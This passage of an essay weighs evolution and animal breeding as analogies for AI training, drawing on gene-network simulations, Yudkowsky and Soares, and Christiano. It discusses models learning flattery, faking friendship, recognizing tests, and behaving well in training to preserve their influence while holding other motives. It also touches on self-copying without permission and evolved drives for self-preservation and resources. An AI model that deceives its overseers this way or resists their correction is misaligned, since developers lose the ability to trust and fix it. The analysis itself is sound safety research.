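Evolutionary simulations show more directly when experience of varied conditions helps with new ones. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved small logic circuits by mutation and selection. Some populations had one fixed goal. For others, the goal changed every 20 generations, but all the goals combined similar parts, such as checking whether two inputs were equal. The researchers then mixed equal numbers of circuits from both kinds of population and set a goal that neither kind had encountered.

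Descendants of the circuits with a varied history took over in about 75% of runs when the new goal combined familiar parts in a new way, and in about 70% when one part was unfamiliar. When the goal was random, neither kind had an advantage. If selection even slightly favoured smaller circuits, the readiness for new goals faded within a few tens of generations once the goal stopped changing.

These results measure how fast a population evolves after its goal changes. A released model has fixed weights, so the closest counterpart is how quickly its developer could retrain it, not how well it would perform without retraining.

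Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, found that varied environments alone were not enough for evolved gene networks to generalise. They simulated networks of genes in environments that favoured three of eight related body patterns in turn. At first the networks became better suited to all eight. Later they kept improving on the three familiar patterns while getting worse on the whole set, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. Random noise in the environments only delayed this. When the simulation penalised connections between genes, the networks came to produce all eight patterns, including the five that no environment had favoured. If the penalty was too strong, they learned nothing useful.

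This result is hard to reconcile with Frank's prediction that more connections improve generalization. The simulated networks may have been too small to reach the second fall in error, but neither work tests that. In both simulations, varied experience helped with targets built from familiar parts. This is a reason to train AI models in varied conditions, but it is not a reason to expect them to behave well in conditions with an unfamiliar structure.

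### Natural selection or breeding

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare AI training to natural selection and draw a bleak conclusion. Their argument appears in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels hoard nuts without planning to survive the winter and breed, because selection could produce an instinct more easily than a brain that plans. People's taste for sugar once led them to nourishing food but now leads them to junk food.

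Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent likewise reinforces whatever most easily produces good behaviour in training. The training data may fit "help the user" and "make the user say that you helped" equally well, and they see chatbots' flattery as a sign that models learned the second. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that new technology turned a small difference between what people pursued and what helped their ancestors into a large one. This is partly why he doubts that the helpfulness of today's AIs will carry over to the future.

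In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish gradient descent from natural selection. A human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, which has to be enough to build a whole brain. Yudkowsky and Soares think this limit strongly favoured simple solutions, and that genes that make people real friends are simpler than genes that encode a complete guide to faking friendship. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much as the genome. They therefore expect gradient descent to favour simple solutions less strongly, and see less reason to expect real honesty from an AI.

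Frank's theory implies almost the opposite, since in it the extra parameters lead a system to simple and general solutions. The evidence for double descent cannot settle this because it concerns errors on tasks, and a model could predict text equally well whether it helped people for their sake or for their approval.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy, mainly because developers can deliberately shape training. He thinks that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the current range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and smartest of these people carefully continued the breeding programme, he finds it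 plausible that it would break down only far beyond current human abilities. He presents this conclusion as tentative and gives little argument for it. In the same post, he also says there is a good chance that AI will disempower humanity.

The history of livestock breeding gives him some support. Dairy breeders noticed the side effects of selecting for milk alone and partly reversed them. They could do so because the faults were visible and they had time to correct them.

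Hatchery fish show a limit of the same argument. Hatcheries selected for fish that do well in tanks and badly in rivers, though nobody intended this. Being able to choose what to reward helps only if the training actually rewards what the developer chose. Animals provide no test of the part of Christiano's claim that concerns abilities far beyond human ones.

Gradient descent may also have advantages over breeding. A breeder must wait for useful variants to appear and then choose among whole animals, while gradient descent adjusts every weight after each batch of examples. A language model can also represent an idea such as "what my developers want", which no dog's genome encodes. Training could in principle tie the model's behaviour to that idea.

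However, a model can understand what its developers want and still not act on it. GPT-4.1 models trained to answer as Hitler when told to adopt an unexpected character sometimes answered as him even when told never to adopt one. Because training is more precise than breeding, it will also follow a mistaken reward more closely, so if users reward flattery, a model may learn it faster than a dog could. Precise changes to weights can also have broad effects, as in emergent misalignment.

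A defender of the evolutionary comparison can reply that breeding leaves out the most important kind of change, which is the arrival of new options. People's tastes diverged from their biological function when technology offered new ways to satisfy them. An AI that could act without human oversight would also have many new options, and some might satisfy its aims without helping anyone. Developers could not fully test for this in advance, because giving a model real power is dangerous and a capable model might realize that a simulation was not real.

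The cattle evidence is barely relevant to this reply, since a cow has only a few more options on pasture than in a barn. The laboratory rats that burrowed within hours of their release are a closer comparison. But they were using abilities that their wild ancestors had needed, and an AI with new powers might have no such history.

Much therefore depends on whether the new options arrive all at once. Christiano expects developers to keep training models as these gradually become more intelligent, so that no single step is drastic. Suppose the correlation between a model's dispositions at one stage of ability and the next is 0.95, and the changes at successive stages are independent. After 20 stages, the correlation with the first would be 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A developer who tested only at the start would know little about the model's final dispositions, but one who tested and corrected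 it at every stage would only need to predict the next stage, where the correlation is 0.95. This protection fails if a fault stays hidden until a late stage or if developers do not stop to correct the faults they find.

Human evolution may be a poor guide to how suddenly AI abilities would improve. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that what animals learn during their lives is lost when their generation dies, and reproduction only slightly changes how common each trait is. A model keeps what it has learned in its weights from one training step to the next. The rapid rise in human abilities may therefore have come from a feature of evolution that AI training lacks. This weakens one reason for expecting a sudden jump, though it does not show that progress will be gradual.

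### Copies, pre-training and recognizable tests

A herd contains many genotypes, but a released model is a single set of weights copied for every user. Suppose that 5% of cows and 5% of training runs have a serious fault that ordinary tests miss. In a herd of 1,000 unrelated cows, about 50 will have the fault. If a developer releases the model from one run, there is a 95% chance that no copy has the fault and a 5% chance that every copy does. The average risk is the same, but the herd's owner can expect a limited loss, while the developer risks a fault that affects all users at once.

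Animal populations also continue to evolve in a new environment. For example, selection removed albino rabbits from feral populations. A model's weights stay the same in use unless someone retrains it, so a fault persists in every copy, even if it harms users, until a developer notices and corrects it.

Selection could still act on AI systems as a group. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich discuss Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. This would require systems to vary, pass on their traits, and spread more or less widely because of those traits. As long as people decide which models to copy and improve, the process is more like breeding than natural selection. Even so, companies that compete for users may favour traits, such as flattery, that nobody would choose on reflection.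 If AI systems could copy themselves without permission, feral animals would be a better comparison.

Language models encounter much more variety in pre-training than a cow does in a barn. A request absent from the fine-tuning data may still resemble something in the pre-training text. This breadth seems to protect skills better than dispositions, since most of the fine-tuned models kept their mathematical ability but not their refusals when requests were written in a new form. Developers instil many of the dispositions they want only in later, narrower training, and these may not generalise as far as the skills do.

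The difference that most weakens the comparison is that a model may recognize a test. When a barn-tested bull's daughters disappoint on pasture, the cause is that grass and weather affect them differently. His earlier daughters did not know that their milk was being recorded. GPT-5.2, however, recognized nearly all records of traditional tests as tests. Recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in it, but it makes different behavior possible even when the task is exactly the same.

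Christiano shares part of this worry. He argues that above some level of ability, models with very different motives would all behave well in training, because doing so preserves their influence over the world. Training would then favour good behaviour but not good motives, and nothing comparable happens in cattle. He also thinks researchers can study this kind of deception before it becomes dangerous. Researchers can also make tests harder to recognize, as OpenAI did by replaying real conversations.
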